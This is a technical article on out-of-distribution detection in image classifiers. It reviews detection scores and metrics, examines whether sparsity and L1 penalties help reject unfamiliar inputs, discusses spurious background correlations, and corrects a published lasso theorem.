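# Sparsity regularisation and out-of-distribution rejection in over-parameterised classifiers

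## Rejecting unfamiliar inputs, and the case for using fewer features

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection aims to flag inputs unlike a classifier's training data instead of assigning them to one of its classes. A network trained only to tell cats from dogs has no output for "neither", so when it is shown an aeroplane it must split its probability between cat and dog, and the split can be very lopsided. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) use this example in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* to illustrate that the network may label the aeroplane confidently if it happens to have the features that separate cats from dogs, even though it looks like neither. They also trained a small network on the cars and trucks in CIFAR-10 (a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes) and showed it dogs. It labelled the dogs as trucks, with nearly the same confidence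 as it had for real trucks.

One proposed way to help a classifier reject unfamiliar inputs is sparsity, which means making the classifier depend on fewer features or weights. A feature is any quantity the classifier uses to make its decision, whether a person measured it (such as the length of an ear) or a network computed it from pixels. Proponents argue that an unfamiliar input has many ways to look familiar to a classifier that uses many features, so training should reduce the number. This argument has been derived for a simple linear model. It is less clear whether it applies to deep networks, and some researchers expect sparsity to make rejection worse.

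### Scores and thresholds

A classifier can reject unfamiliar inputs by computing a single number for each input, the out-of-distribution (OOD) score, and comparing it with a threshold. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a public benchmark for OOD detection, uses high scores for unfamiliar inputs. Here a higher score always means "more like the training data", so the detector accepts an input $x$ when $S(x) > \tau$ and rejects it otherwise. *Shaping Parameter Contribution Patterns for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Xu and Yang, 2026) gives the usual choice of $\tau$, the value at which the detector accepts about 95% of in-distribution (ID) inputs, which come from the same distribution as the training data. Choosing $\tau$ this way requires no OOD examples, which is convenient because nobody knows in advance what the unfamiliar inputs will be.

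Most scores start from the logits, the classifier's raw outputs $f_1(x), \dots, f_K(x)$, one for each of the $K$ classes. The softmax function turns them into probabilities that sum to one:

$$p_k(x) = \frac{e^{f_k(x)}}{\sum_{i=1}^{K} e^{f_i(x)}}$$

The oldest score in common use is the maximum softmax probability, $\max_k p_k(x)$. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) proposed it as a baseline in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*. They knew it was a poor absolute measure of confidence. When they fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits, its average top probability was 91%. They argued that real digits tend to get even higher values, and rejecting inputs below a threshold requires only that difference.

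However, adding the same constant to every logit leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged. Logits of (12, 4) and (8, 0) both give the first class a probability of about 0.9997, although the first input produced much larger outputs. The maximum logit, $\max_k f_k(x)$, keeps that information. *Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings* (Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues, 2019) recommends it for classifiers with hundreds of classes, where an ordinary photograph may get a low softmax probability because several similar-looking classes share the probability.

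The energy score uses all the logits at once. Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, define the energy as

$$E(x) = -T \log \sum_{i=1}^{K} e^{f_i(x)/T}$$

where $T$ is a temperature, usually 1, and take $-E(x)$ as the score. For the two inputs above, $-E$ is about 12 and about 8. They give a real pair as well: a CIFAR-10 photograph and a picture of a house number got softmax probabilities of 1.0 and 0.99 from the same network, but negative energies of 11.19 and 7.11.

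A different family of scores ignores the logits and measures distance in feature space. The features are usually the activations $h(x)$ of the penultimate layer, the numbers that the final layer combines into logits. *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (2018) uses the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far $h(x)$ lies from the mean $\mu_c$ of the nearest class, after allowing for how widely the features vary and how they vary together. The original method computes such a score at every layer. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (2025) gives the compact form,

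$$S(x) = -\min_{c} \, (h(x)-\mu_c)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (h(x)-\mu_c)$$

with one covariance matrix $\Sigma$ for all the classes, and a variant that first scales every feature vector to length one. *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors* (2022) drops the class means and uses the distance from the scaled features to the $k$-th nearest training example.

### AUROC and FPR95

Two numbers recur in nearly every experiment on OOD detection. Suppose a detector scores five ID inputs and five OOD inputs as follows.

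| Inputs | Scores |
| --- | --- |
| ID | 10, 9, 8, 6, 4 |
| OOD | 7, 5, 3, 2, 1 |

AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a random ID input scores higher than a random OOD input. Random scoring would give 0.5 on average. The five ID and five OOD inputs form 25 pairs. The ID inputs with scores 10, 9 and 8 score higher than all five OOD inputs, the one with 6 scores higher than four, and the one with 4 scores higher than three, so AUROC is 22/25, or 0.88.

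FPR95 is the share of OOD inputs that the detector accepts when its threshold accepts 95% of ID inputs, so lower is better. With only five ID inputs, the threshold must accept all of them, so it is set just below the lowest ID score, 4. The detector then also accepts the OOD inputs with scores 7 and 5, and FPR95 is 40%. FPR95 depends heavily on the few ID inputs that look least typical. If the lowest-scoring ID input scored 0 instead of 4, AUROC would fall to 0.76, but FPR95 would rise to 100%.

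FPR95 and AUROC can therefore rank scores differently. On a set of texture photographs, with a CIFAR-10 network, Liu and colleagues found that energy improved FPR95 from 59.3% to 52.8% over the softmax probability but worsened AUROC from 88.5% to 85.2%. The 91% confidence on noise can be tolerable because the same digit classifier had an AUROC of 90% against that noise, as measured by Hendrycks and Gimpel. But a classifier with a respectable AUROC can still accept many unfamiliar inputs. Across 14 pretrained ImageNet networks and three OOD datasets, Li and colleagues found an average FPR95 of 66.5% for the softmax probability and above 60% for the maximum logit and energy, which means that these networks accept most of the unfamiliar images at the usual threshold.

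### Rejecting an input and coping with a changed one

Out-of-distribution (OOD) generalisation means classifying inputs correctly when the inputs have shifted but the classes have not. For example, Zhang and colleagues hold that a classifier trained on sharp photographs of dogs should still recognise a dog in a blurred one. OOD rejection concerns inputs that belong to none of the classes, such as a photograph of an aeroplane when the classifier has no aeroplane class.

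Training a classifier to reject new classes can make it less accurate on shifted images of the classes it already knows. Li and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network with outlier exposure, which adds unrelated images to the training set and pushes the network towards giving every class equal probability on them. The network became better at rejecting new classes on most of their test sets, but its accuracy on shifted images of the old classes fell by over 10%.

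The best theoretical case for sparsity may be about generalisation rather than rejection. *Sparsity and Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2026) proves a theorem about labelling rules that depend on only $k$ of $n$ available features. If the true rule is of this kind, then with high probability any such rule that fits enough training examples will also be accurate on a new distribution, if the new distribution overlaps enough with the old one on the features that the two rules use. The other features can change in any way. The required number of examples grows with $k \log n$, so rules that use fewer features need less data. This kind of generalisation is desirable for a blurred dog, which should still be labelled a dog. But the theorem assumes that every input has a correct label among the classes, so it does not cover an aeroplane that belongs to none of them, and whose novelty may lie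 entirely in features that a sparse rule does not use.

Benchmarks separate near-OOD inputs, which closely resemble the training classes, from far-OOD inputs, which do not. For a CIFAR-10 classifier, Zhang and colleagues count photographs of other objects (bottles, apples) as near, and digits, textures and scenery as far. *OpenOOD* (2022), the first version of their benchmark, describes near-OOD inputs as changing only the class, and far-OOD inputs as also changing the look of the image. ImageNet's thousand classes are so varied that Zhang and colleagues could not separate near from far by meaning, so they grouped the datasets by how difficult they were for detectors. Because of this grouping, far-OOD inputs are easier on ImageNet by definition. For CIFAR-10, where the grouping is by content, Xu and Yang reproduce benchmark results in which energy has an FPR95 of 61% on near-OOD inputs and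 42% on far-OOD inputs.

### Two penalties and a pruning rule

Training a classifier means choosing weights $w$ that make a loss $L(w)$ small. A penalty adds a cost for the weights themselves. The L1 penalty, or lasso, uses their absolute values, and the L2 penalty (ridge, or weight decay) uses their squares:

$$\text{L1:}\quad L(w) + \lambda \sum_j |w_j| \qquad\qquad \text{L2:}\quad L(w) + \frac{\lambda}{2} \sum_j w_j^2$$

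The coefficient $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. L1 and L2 penalties look similar, but only L1 sets weights exactly to zero, as an example with one weight shows. Suppose the loss is $\tfrac{1}{2}(w - 0.3)^2$, so the best weight without a penalty is 0.3. Minimising the penalised loss gives $w = \max(0.3 - \lambda,\, 0)$ under L1 and $w = 0.3/(1+\lambda)$ under L2.

| Penalty strength λ | Weight under L1 | Weight under L2 |
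| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.27 |
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.23 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.075 |

The L1 penalty pulls the weight towards zero with a constant force $\lambda$, however small the weight is. At zero, the data pull the other way with a force of 0.3, so the weight stays at zero once $\lambda$ reaches 0.3. The L2 penalty pulls with force $\lambda w$, which shrinks with the weight, so near zero the pull from the data is always stronger. In a linear model, a feature with zero weight has no effect on the decision, so training with the L1 penalty also selects features.

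Pruning is the usual way to make deep networks sparse. It removes weights or units, most often those that matter least by some measure. In *Average of Pruning*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2023) use the lasso to derive their argument for sparsity, but they consider the lasso unsuitable for neural networks and prune instead. They train the network, remove the 20% of weights with the smallest magnitudes, reset the remaining weights to their values from early in training, and repeat.

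### What "over-parameterised" means

Sparsity is meant to reduce over-parameterisation, a term with two meanings. In the first, a model has more parameters than training examples. For example, the digit classifier of Hendrycks and Gimpel has 200,704 weights in its first layer alone (784 pixels × 256 units), but only 60,000 training images. In the second, a model has more features than its task needs. A linear classifier with 50,000 weakly informative inputs is over-parameterised in this sense even with unlimited data.

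Cheng and colleagues argue that once an over-parameterised network has driven its training error close to zero, further training makes it memorise examples and, in doing so, pick up redundant and noisy features that are common to many datasets. These shared features have similar distributions in ID and OOD inputs, so they can't be used to tell the two apart, whereas distinguishing features, whose distributions differ, help rejection. As evidence, they widened a network step by step and found that test accuracy kept rising while AUROC rose at first and then fell. This fits their account, but widening a network adds both parameters and room for features, so the result doesn't show which of these made AUROC fall. Their linear model isolates the effect of excess features, because it derives the classifier from the data distribution itself and doesn't depend on the number of examples.

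### Where sparsity can go

Researchers impose sparsity in four different places, and a result about one need not hold for another.

- The feature weights of a linear model. A zero weight removes a feature completely.
- All the weights of a network. Pruning thins the connections, but a feature survives as long as the remaining weights still compute it.
- The final-layer weights, after training. Each logit is a sum of contributions, a contribution being a final-layer weight times the activation it multiplies (plus a constant for the class). Removing some of them changes the logits and leaves the features themselves alone.
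- The activations. *Sparsity as a Key* (2026) trains a sparse autoencoder, a second network that re-expresses a classifier's internal features as a long list of numbers of which only the $k$ largest may differ from zero. For each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes it picks out the 5% of these units with the highest average activation, and the sets for different classes hardly overlap.

Contributions can be sparse even when no weight is zero, because a zero activation also makes a zero contribution.

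A classifier that uses fewer features has fewer ways to mistake an unfamiliar input for one of its training classes. But the removed features may include those that would have shown the input was new.

Ordinary training already leaves some of that evidence out. When Li and colleagues trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, it reached 95% accuracy without needing to tell cats from dogs. Dogs were very close to cats in its feature space, and the Mahalanobis distance separated dogs from the training classes with an AUROC of 0.537, barely above chance. Nothing in the training specifically pushed the network to use few features, and a penalty encouraging it to use fewer seems unlikely to have helped.

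Xu and Yang also worry about the features that remain. If a few final-layer weights dominate a prediction, an OOD input that happens to trigger them will get a confident label, so they prefer to spread the decision over more weights. They list both the L1 penalty and over-parameterisation among the causes of this imbalance, whereas Cheng and colleagues blame over-parameterisation for the opposite problem of using too many features.

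## How features shared with unfamiliar inputs cause false acceptance

A classifier that adds up many shared features can give an unfamiliar input a large logit, because those features look the same as they do in the training data. Cheng and colleagues work this out in a linear model with two equally common classes, $y = +1$ and $y = -1$. Each input is a list of $d+1$ numbers. The first is a distinguishing feature and the other $d$ are shared features:

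$$\text{ID:}\quad x \sim \mathcal{N}(y\,\mu_{\text{ID}},\ \sigma^2 I), \qquad \mu_{\text{ID}} = (1, \eta, \dots, \eta)$$

$$\text{OOD:}\quad x \sim \mathcal{N}(q\,\mu_{\text{OOD}},\ \sigma^2 I), \qquad \mu_{\text{OOD}} = (0, \eta, \dots, \eta)$$

Each feature equals its mean plus independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$. The distinguishing feature has mean 1 or −1 in ID inputs, depending on the class, and mean 0 in OOD inputs. A shared feature has mean $\eta$ or $-\eta$ in both. An OOD input has no class, so the data model assigns it a random sign $q$, and all its shared features have mean $q\eta$.

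Cheng and colleagues assume that shared features are weak and plentiful, and their worked example uses $\eta = 0.01$ and $\sigma = 1$. A classifier using only one such feature would be right 50.4% of the time, while one using only 50,000 of them would be right 98.7% of the time, so relying on many shared features can make a classifier accurate.

### The classifier and its two kinds of error

The Bayes classifier is the most accurate classifier possible for a known data distribution. It picks the class under which the input is more likely. When both classes have the same Gaussian noise, the log of the likelihood ratio is

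$$\log \frac{p(x \mid y=+1)}{p(x \mid y=-1)} = \frac{\lVert x + \mu_{\text{ID}} \rVert^2 - \lVert x - \mu_{\text{ID}} \rVert^2}{2\sigma^2} = \frac{2\,\mu_{\text{ID}}^\top x}{\sigma^2}$$

Only the sign matters for the decision, so the constant $2/\sigma^2$ can go. This leaves

$$f(x) = x_1 + \eta \sum_{i=2}^{d+1} x_i$$

Each feature's weight equals the feature's average value in class +1. The classifier predicts +1 if $f(x)$ is positive and −1 if it is negative, and uses $|f(x)|$ as the OOD score.

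Both kinds of error follow from the mean and variance of $f$. For an ID input of class +1, the distinguishing feature adds 1 to the mean and $\sigma^2$ to the variance. Each shared feature adds $\eta \cdot \eta = \eta^2$ to the mean and $\eta^2\sigma^2$ to the variance. Writing $m = d\eta^2$ for the total from the shared features, the ID mean $a$, the OOD mean $b$ (for $q = +1$) and the common standard deviation $s$ are

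$$a = 1 + m, \qquad b = m, \qquad s = \sigma\sqrt{1+m}$$

The classifier mislabels an ID input of class +1 when $f$ is negative. With $\Phi$ for the standard normal distribution function, the ID error is

$$\Phi\left(-\frac{a}{s}\right) = \Phi\left(-\frac{\sqrt{1+m}}{\sigma}\right)$$

The detector wrongly accepts an OOD input when $|f|$ exceeds the threshold $\delta$, which happens when $f$ is above $\delta$ or below $-\delta$. The false-acceptance rate is therefore

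$$\Phi\left(\frac{m - \delta}{s}\right) + \Phi\left(-\frac{m + \delta}{s}\right)$$

Adding shared features reduces the ID error but increases false acceptance at a fixed threshold. Cheng and colleagues plotted both against $d$ and found that the ID error falls slowly while false acceptance rises sharply. They saw the same tendency at several thresholds and concluded that a fairly small $d$ gives the better trade-off.

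However, a fixed threshold exaggerates the harm, because shared features make all the logits larger, including those of ID inputs. At $\delta = 2$, increasing the number of shared features from 0 to 50,000 raises false acceptance from 5% to 89%, but it also raises the acceptance of ID inputs from 16% to 95%. In practice, the threshold would be adjusted as the ID scores changed.

### AUROC in the Gaussian model

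AUROC avoids the problem because it compares ID and OOD scores directly, and in this model it has an exact formula. Flipping the sign of a logit doesn't change its absolute value, so we can assume $y = +1$ and $q = +1$. Let $A$ be the logit of a random ID input and $B$ that of a random OOD input. The ID input scores higher when $|A| > |B|$. This is equivalent to $A^2 - B^2 = (A-B)(A+B)$ being positive, that is, to $A-B$ and $A+B$ having the same sign.

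Both are Gaussian with variance $2s^2$, and their means are $a-b$ and $a+b$. Their covariance is $\text{Var}(A) - \text{Var}(B) = 0$, so they are independent and their probabilities multiply:

$$\text{AUROC} = \Phi(u)\,\Phi(v) + \Phi(-u)\,\Phi(-v), \qquad u = \frac{a-b}{s\sqrt{2}}, \quad v = \frac{a+b}{s\sqrt{2}}$$

The values below are calculations from the model with $\sigma = 1$ and $\eta = 0.01$, not measurements on a trained classifier.

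| Shared features d | m | ID error | AUROC | FPR95 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 15.9% | 0.635 | 91.8% |
| 10,000 | 1 | 7.9% | 0.666 | 89.5% |
| 50,000 | 5 | 0.7% | 0.613 | 89.3% |
| 200,000 | 20 | 0.0002% | 0.561 | 92.3% |

Some shared features help rejection and many hurt it. AUROC peaks at 0.667 with about 8,000 shared features, and it falls below its starting value once there are more than about 31,000. The same formula explains the rise and the fall if we rewrite it as

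$$\text{AUROC} = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\big(2\Phi(u)-1\big)\big(2\Phi(v)-1\big)$$

The factor with $u$ shrinks as $d$ grows. Shared features raise the ID and OOD means equally, so the gap between them stays at 1, but noise in those features widens the spread from 1 to 4.6 at $d = 200{,}000$. The factor with $v$ grows because shared features move the OOD mean away from zero. With no shared features, OOD logits centre on zero, and noise in either direction increases their magnitude. Once the mean is well away from zero, noise towards zero reduces the magnitude, so only half of the noise makes false acceptance more likely. This gain is nearly complete by $d = 50{,}000$, and after that only the widening spread matters.

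The pattern also appears when the distinguishing feature is stronger. If the feature averages 2 instead of 1, the AUROCs for the same four values of $d$ are 0.855, 0.874, 0.827 and 0.718.

The possible gain from removing shared features is modest in this example. Reducing $d$ from 50,000 to 10,000 raises AUROC by 0.05 but makes the ID error eleven times as large. FPR95 hardly changes, and the detector accepts about nine in ten OOD inputs at every $d$ in the table.

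The harm also depends on the assumption that all the shared features of an OOD input lean the same way. For a photograph of an aeroplane, this means that thousands of slight cues all happen to favour "cat", or all happen to favour "dog". If each shared feature leaned at random instead, its individual distribution would still be the same in ID and OOD inputs, but the leanings would mostly cancel in the sum. The OOD mean would be close to zero, and AUROC at $d = 50{,}000$ would be 0.92 instead of 0.61. Shared features therefore cause false acceptance when they occur together in the combination that the classifier associates with a class.

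### Many weak features or one strong background

A background that often appears with a class is a spurious feature, meaning that it predicts the label in the training data without defining the class. If most training photographs of waterbirds show water, water is evidence for "waterbird", and a photograph of a boat on a lake contains the same evidence.

A single strong background feature affects the Bayes classifier exactly as many weak features do. A shared feature with average $\sqrt{m}$ gets weight $\sqrt{m}$, so it adds $m$ to the mean of the logit and $m\sigma^2$ to its variance, the same amounts as the $d$ weak features together. One background feature with an average of 2.24 therefore gives the same ID error, false acceptance and AUROC as 50,000 features with an average of 0.01.

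The two cases have different remedies. Cheng and colleagues' lasso solution drops the features with the smallest averages first, so it would remove the 50,000 weak features early but would drop the distinguishing feature before the strong background. However, a person can often name the background, and a researcher can control how closely it correlates with the label, which nobody can do for 50,000 unnamed weak features.

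*On the Impact of Spurious Correlation for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Ming, Yin and Li, 2021) divides image features into invariant features, which are essential to the class (a bird's beak or claws), and environmental features, which are not (the water). A spurious OOD input has a familiar environment but no object from the training classes. A non-spurious OOD input has neither, such as an indoor cat shown to a classifier of waterbirds and landbirds.

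Their theory uses almost the same Gaussian model, with the invariant features $z_{\text{inv}}$ as the distinguishing ones and the environmental features $z_e$ as the shared ones, but it allows the environmental means and variances to differ between environments. A classifier that must work equally well in all environments need not learn to ignore the background, because some direction $p$ in the space of environmental features can have the same ratio of mean to variance, $\beta$, in every environment, which makes the background along $p$ as stable a cue as the bird. Such a direction exists if there are no more environments than environmental features and the environmental means are linearly independent.

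They then consider an OOD input whose object carries no evidence about either class. When the classes are equally common, the classifier's probability for class +1 is

$$P(y=+1) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-2\beta\, p^\top z_e}}$$

which depends on the background alone. To reach confidence $c$, the background needs $p^\top z_e = \frac{1}{2\beta}\log\frac{c}{1-c}$. With $\beta = 1$, a value of 2.3 is enough for 99% confidence. This proves that OOD inputs with any level of confidence exist, but it doesn't tell us how common they are.

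### Spurious correlation in trained networks

Ming and colleagues tested how often real networks make this mistake by training them on three datasets. One of these, Waterbirds, shows waterbirds and landbirds on water or land backgrounds. The team set the share $r$ of waterbirds on water, and of landbirds on land, to 0.5, 0.7 or 0.9, where 0.5 makes the background uninformative. The spurious OOD inputs were scenes of land and water without birds. The non-spurious ones came from three other datasets, two of scenes and one of house numbers. The experiments used the energy score and a ResNet-18, a common image network, and the results are averages over four runs.

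| Correlation r | FPR95, spurious OOD | FPR95, non-spurious OOD (average) | ID accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 59.9% | 19.2% | 96.9% |
| 0.7 | 74.2% | 37.4% | 96.6% |
| 0.9 | 74.4% | 51.3% | 94.7% |

The classifier was clearly using the background. On average, it labelled 93.9% of the water scenes as waterbirds and 80.7% of the land scenes as landbirds. Rejection also got worse as the correlation rose, but the evidence on Waterbirds is weaker than the averages suggest, because the FPR95 for spurious inputs varied between runs with a standard deviation of 12 to 13 percentage points and the increase from $r = 0.5$ to $r = 0.9$ was only 14.5 points.

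Ming and colleagues got a clearer result with coloured digits. They trained a classifier to tell 0 from 1 on backgrounds of four colours, with two colours matched to each digit. As the probability of each matching colour rose from 0.25 (no correlation) to 0.35 and 0.45, FPR95 for other digits on the same colours rose from 5.4% to 13.5% and 30.5%. ID accuracy stayed above 99.9% throughout, so the usual accuracy test would not have revealed the problem.

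The third dataset, CelebA, consists of photographs of celebrities. The network was trained to tell grey hair from other hair, using data in which most people with grey hair were men. The spurious OOD inputs were bald men, and the network labelled 86.5% of them as grey-haired. Raising the correlation from 0.7 to 0.8 increased FPR95 only from 70.2% to 71.3%, but this is a narrow range of correlations.

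Two results on Waterbirds don't fit the Gaussian model well. First, at $r = 0.5$ the background carries no information about the label, so the Bayes classifier would give it no weight, yet the network still accepted 60% of the scenes without birds. Something other than the correlation must cause most of these errors, and the network may be representing the background anyway. Second, the correlation increased FPR95 more for non-spurious inputs (by 32 points) than for spurious ones. Non-spurious inputs are meant to lack the training backgrounds, so a shared background can't be the whole explanation. The scene datasets may resemble the training backgrounds more than the definition allows, but that wouldn't explain why FPR95 also rose for house numbers.

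Ming and colleagues also found that, on Waterbirds at $r = 0.7$, replacing the softmax probability with the Mahalanobis distance cut FPR95 from 47.5% to 0.8% on non-spurious inputs, but only from 74.7% to 69.4% on spurious ones. The best score they tried, which uses correlations between activations at many layers, still accepted 58% of the spurious inputs. An unrelated image is easy to reject by distance because its features are far from anything in the training data, but the features of an empty lake remain close to those of the waterbird photographs.

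### Training a network not to use the background

Ming and colleagues found that five training methods from research on OOD generalisation did little to reduce false acceptance. The methods are all intended to make a classifier work in new environments, and they should help if reliance on the background causes false acceptance and they remove that reliance. On Waterbirds at $r = 0.7$, FPR95 for spurious inputs was 74.2% with ordinary training and between 70.8% and 73.8% with the five methods. On CelebA, one of the five was slightly worse than ordinary training.

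Zhang and Ranganath (2023), in *Robustness to Spurious Correlations Improves Semantic Out-of-Distribution Detection*, argue that these methods failed because they never made the classifier robust to the background. Ming and colleagues had defined the environments by background, so one contained only water and another only land. Methods that seek a rule that works in every environment need the relationship between background and label to differ across environments. If each environment has a single background, doing well in one does not restrict the classifier in the other. A different method in the comparison forces the features to carry no information about the background, which can also remove information about the birds when waterbirds are mostly on water.

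Their own remedy is to reweight the training examples so that background and label become independent. An example with label $y$ and background $z$ gets the weight

$$\frac{p(y)}{p(y \mid z)}$$

Suppose the classes are equally common and 90% of each class has its usual background. A waterbird on water gets weight 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56, and a waterbird on land gets 0.5/0.1, or 5. Out of 100 waterbirds, the 90 on water and the 10 on land then each have a total weight of 50. The background no longer predicts the label, so using it doesn't help the classifier.

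Reweighting is a method for OOD generalisation. Its theoretical guarantee covers classifying birds correctly when the relationship between birds and backgrounds changes, but not rejecting a lake without birds, so Zhang and Ranganath measured that separately. On Waterbirds at a correlation of 0.7, reweighting raised the energy score's AUROC on spurious OOD inputs from 82.1% to 86.9%, averaged over four runs. Each figure has a standard error of about 1.6 points, so the gain is roughly twice its own standard error. The best of the five methods that Ming and colleagues tried had gained 2 points over its own baseline. With reweighting, logit-based scores rejected non-spurious OOD inputs as well as before or better.

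Zhang and Ranganath expected distance scores to fail for a different reason. Even if the final layer ignores the background, the features may still contain it, which makes an empty lake look closer to the training data. They therefore added a penalty on the information that the features and the label together carry about the background. The penalty generally improved detection of spurious inputs with the Mahalanobis distance, but not on coloured digits, and the CelebA results at a correlation of 0.9 varied too much between runs to be conclusive.

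Reweighting removes only a shared feature that somebody has identified beforehand, which Zhang and Ranganath acknowledge as a limitation. Exact labels may not be necessary, however. On Waterbirds, using the outer border of each image as a stand-in for the background worked about as well as using labels for land or water. A sparsity penalty doesn't require anyone to identify the shared feature, but it therefore provides no way to separate background features from features of the bird, such as its beak.

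### Later tests on five datasets

*Spurious-Aware Prototype Refinement for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Zohrabi, Hasani and colleagues, 2025) tests eleven existing scores and one new one on five datasets with spurious OOD inputs. The OOD inputs for Waterbirds and CelebA are again empty scenes and bald men, respectively. UrbanCars has city and country cars, each with a typical background and a typical object nearby, and its OOD inputs keep the background and object but have no car. The other two datasets have many more classes. One has 24 animal classes, with two further animals held out as OOD inputs. The other has 100 ImageNet classes, and its OOD photographs show only a misleading cue, such as a bird feeder. The table gives AUROC in per cent for five of the twelve scores.

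| Score | Waterbirds | CelebA | UrbanCars | Animals | ImageNet classes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Softmax probability | 62.3 | 46.0 | 38.5 | 79.7 | 83.1 |
| Energy | 62.0 | 45.4 | 38.4 | 79.9 | 80.6 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 90.2 | 57.8 | 91.8 | 62.9 | 58.4 |
| Nearest neighbours | 98.6 | 54.5 | 91.1 | 79.7 | 77.4 |
| SPROD (their method) | 98.8 | 61.6 | 97.4 | 82.1 | 85.3 |

On CelebA and UrbanCars, the softmax probability and energy did worse than chance, meaning they tended to give OOD inputs higher scores than ID inputs. This can't happen in Cheng and colleagues' model, where AUROC is always above 0.5 because $u$ and $v$ are always positive.

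Zohrabi and colleagues describe ID inputs whose background conflicts with their class, such as a city car in the countryside. The conflict lowers the classifier's confidence, so these inputs can score below a background with no car, which has no conflicting evidence and gets high confidence. In the linear model with the classifier for $d = 10{,}000$, the shared features contribute as much to the average logit as the distinguishing feature does. If the shared features of an ID input lean towards the wrong class, the two contributions cancel and the average logit is 0. OOD logits still average 1 in size, and AUROC for these ID inputs against OOD inputs is 0.43. A detector that relies on shared features can therefore reject unusual members of the training classes while accepting inputs that belong to none of them.

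SPROD allows for these unusual members. It first represents each class by the average of its feature vectors and finds the training examples that are closer to another class's average. It then gives those examples separate averages, reassigns every example in the class to its nearest average, recomputes the averages, and scores a new input by its distance to the nearest one. Part of the failure comes from the score rather than the features. When Zohrabi and colleagues kept the same features and averages but converted the distances into softmax probabilities, rejection became much worse on two-class datasets and only somewhat worse on those with many classes.

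However, distance helps on only some datasets. The Mahalanobis distance performed far better than energy on Waterbirds and UrbanCars but much worse on the two datasets with many classes. On CelebA, every method had an FPR95 above 93%.

The nearest-neighbour score had an FPR95 of 4.8% on Waterbirds, where the scores that Ming and colleagues tested had accepted most of the spurious inputs. This may be partly because Ming and colleagues trained their whole network on the birds. Zohrabi and colleagues found that training a pretrained network further on Waterbirds generally made rejection worse, especially for distance scores.

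## What an L1 penalty changes as its strength rises

Cheng and colleagues propose the L1 penalty, or lasso, to make a linear classifier rely less on shared features. The penalty shrinks the weights of weak features proportionally more than those of strong ones, and in the Gaussian model the shared features are the weak ones. Their theorem gives the classifier's weights at every penalty strength λ, but the proof contains an error, and the correct λ for removing the shared features is about half the stated one. The correction doesn't change which classifiers the lasso can produce, and the one with the best AUROC still uses every feature.

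### The lasso theorem

The lasso classifier is trained to output the label, +1 or −1, with as little squared error as possible. It minimises

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\tfrac{1}{2}\left(\frac{w^\top x}{\sigma} - y\right)^2\right] + \lambda \sum_j |w_j|$$

where the average is over ID inputs. The theorem of Cheng and colleagues says that the resulting classifier is

$$f(x) = (1-\lambda)_+\, x_1 + \sum_{i=2}^{d+1} (\eta - \lambda)_+\, x_i$$

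where $(\cdot)_+$ turns negative numbers into zero. With $\eta = 0.01$, a penalty of 0.005 would halve the weight of every shared feature but take only 0.5% off the weight of the distinguishing feature. The shared features all have the same average, so they would all vanish together at $\lambda = \eta$. The distinguishing feature would survive until $\lambda = 1$.

With 50,000 shared features, they found that the false-acceptance rate fell rapidly as the penalty strength $\lambda$ rose, while the in-distribution error increased. They concluded that the better trade-off lies near $\lambda = \eta$.

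Subtracting a constant from each weight and stopping at zero is called soft thresholding. The theorem's source for it is a standard statistics textbook. The book's table, reproduced in Tibshirani and Wasserman's *A Closer Look at Sparse Regression*, gives the formula only for orthonormal features, meaning that the product of any two different features averages zero over the data and the square of each feature averages one (up to a scaling convention). The features in the Gaussian model don't satisfy either condition.

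### Correcting the proof

The proof assumes that the matrix of average products, $\mathbb{E}[xx^\top/\sigma^2]$, is the identity. It also uses $\mathbb{E}[xy/\sigma] = \mu$, where $\mu = (1, \eta, \dots, \eta)$, which requires $\sigma = 1$. But with $\sigma = 1$, the distinguishing feature has a mean of 1 or −1 and a variance of 1, so its square averages 2. The full matrix is

$$\mathbb{E}[xx^\top] = I + \mu\mu^\top$$

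Within one class, the features are independent and their covariance is the identity matrix. Across both classes they are correlated, because they all tend to be positive in class +1 and negative in class −1. The correlation between two shared features is only about 0.0001, but each is correlated with 49,999 others, and the combined effect matters.

To find the correct weights, set $\sigma = 1$ and expand the squared error. Up to a constant, the classifier minimises

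$$\tfrac{1}{2}\, w^\top (I + \mu\mu^\top)\, w - \mu^\top w + \lambda \sum_j |w_j|$$

At the minimum, the derivative with respect to any positive weight is zero:

$$w_j + \mu_j\,(\mu^\top w) - \mu_j + \lambda = 0$$

Rearranging, and setting to zero any weight that would otherwise be negative, gives

$$w_j = (\kappa \mu_j - \lambda)_+, \qquad \kappa = 1 - \mu^\top w$$

The published formula has 1 in place of $\kappa$. Since $\mu^\top w$ is the average output for class +1, $\kappa$ is how far that average falls short of its target of 1. This shortfall shrinks as the other features predict the label better, which leaves less reason to keep a weak feature.

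While all the weights are positive, substituting them into the definition of $\kappa$ gives

$$\kappa = \frac{1 + \lambda \sum_j \mu_j}{1 + \sum_j \mu_j^2} = \frac{1 + \lambda(1 + d\eta)}{2 + d\eta^2}$$

Once the shared features have gone, only $\mu_1 = 1$ remains in the sums and $\kappa = (1+\lambda)/2$. The shared features reach zero when $\kappa\eta = \lambda$, so

$$\lambda = \frac{\eta}{2 - \eta}$$

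For $\eta = 0.01$ this is 0.00503, about half the stated value. At that point the distinguishing feature alone produces an average output of about 0.5, which leaves only half of the target for the shared features to fit. The published formula would still give them half of their original weight relative to the distinguishing feature.

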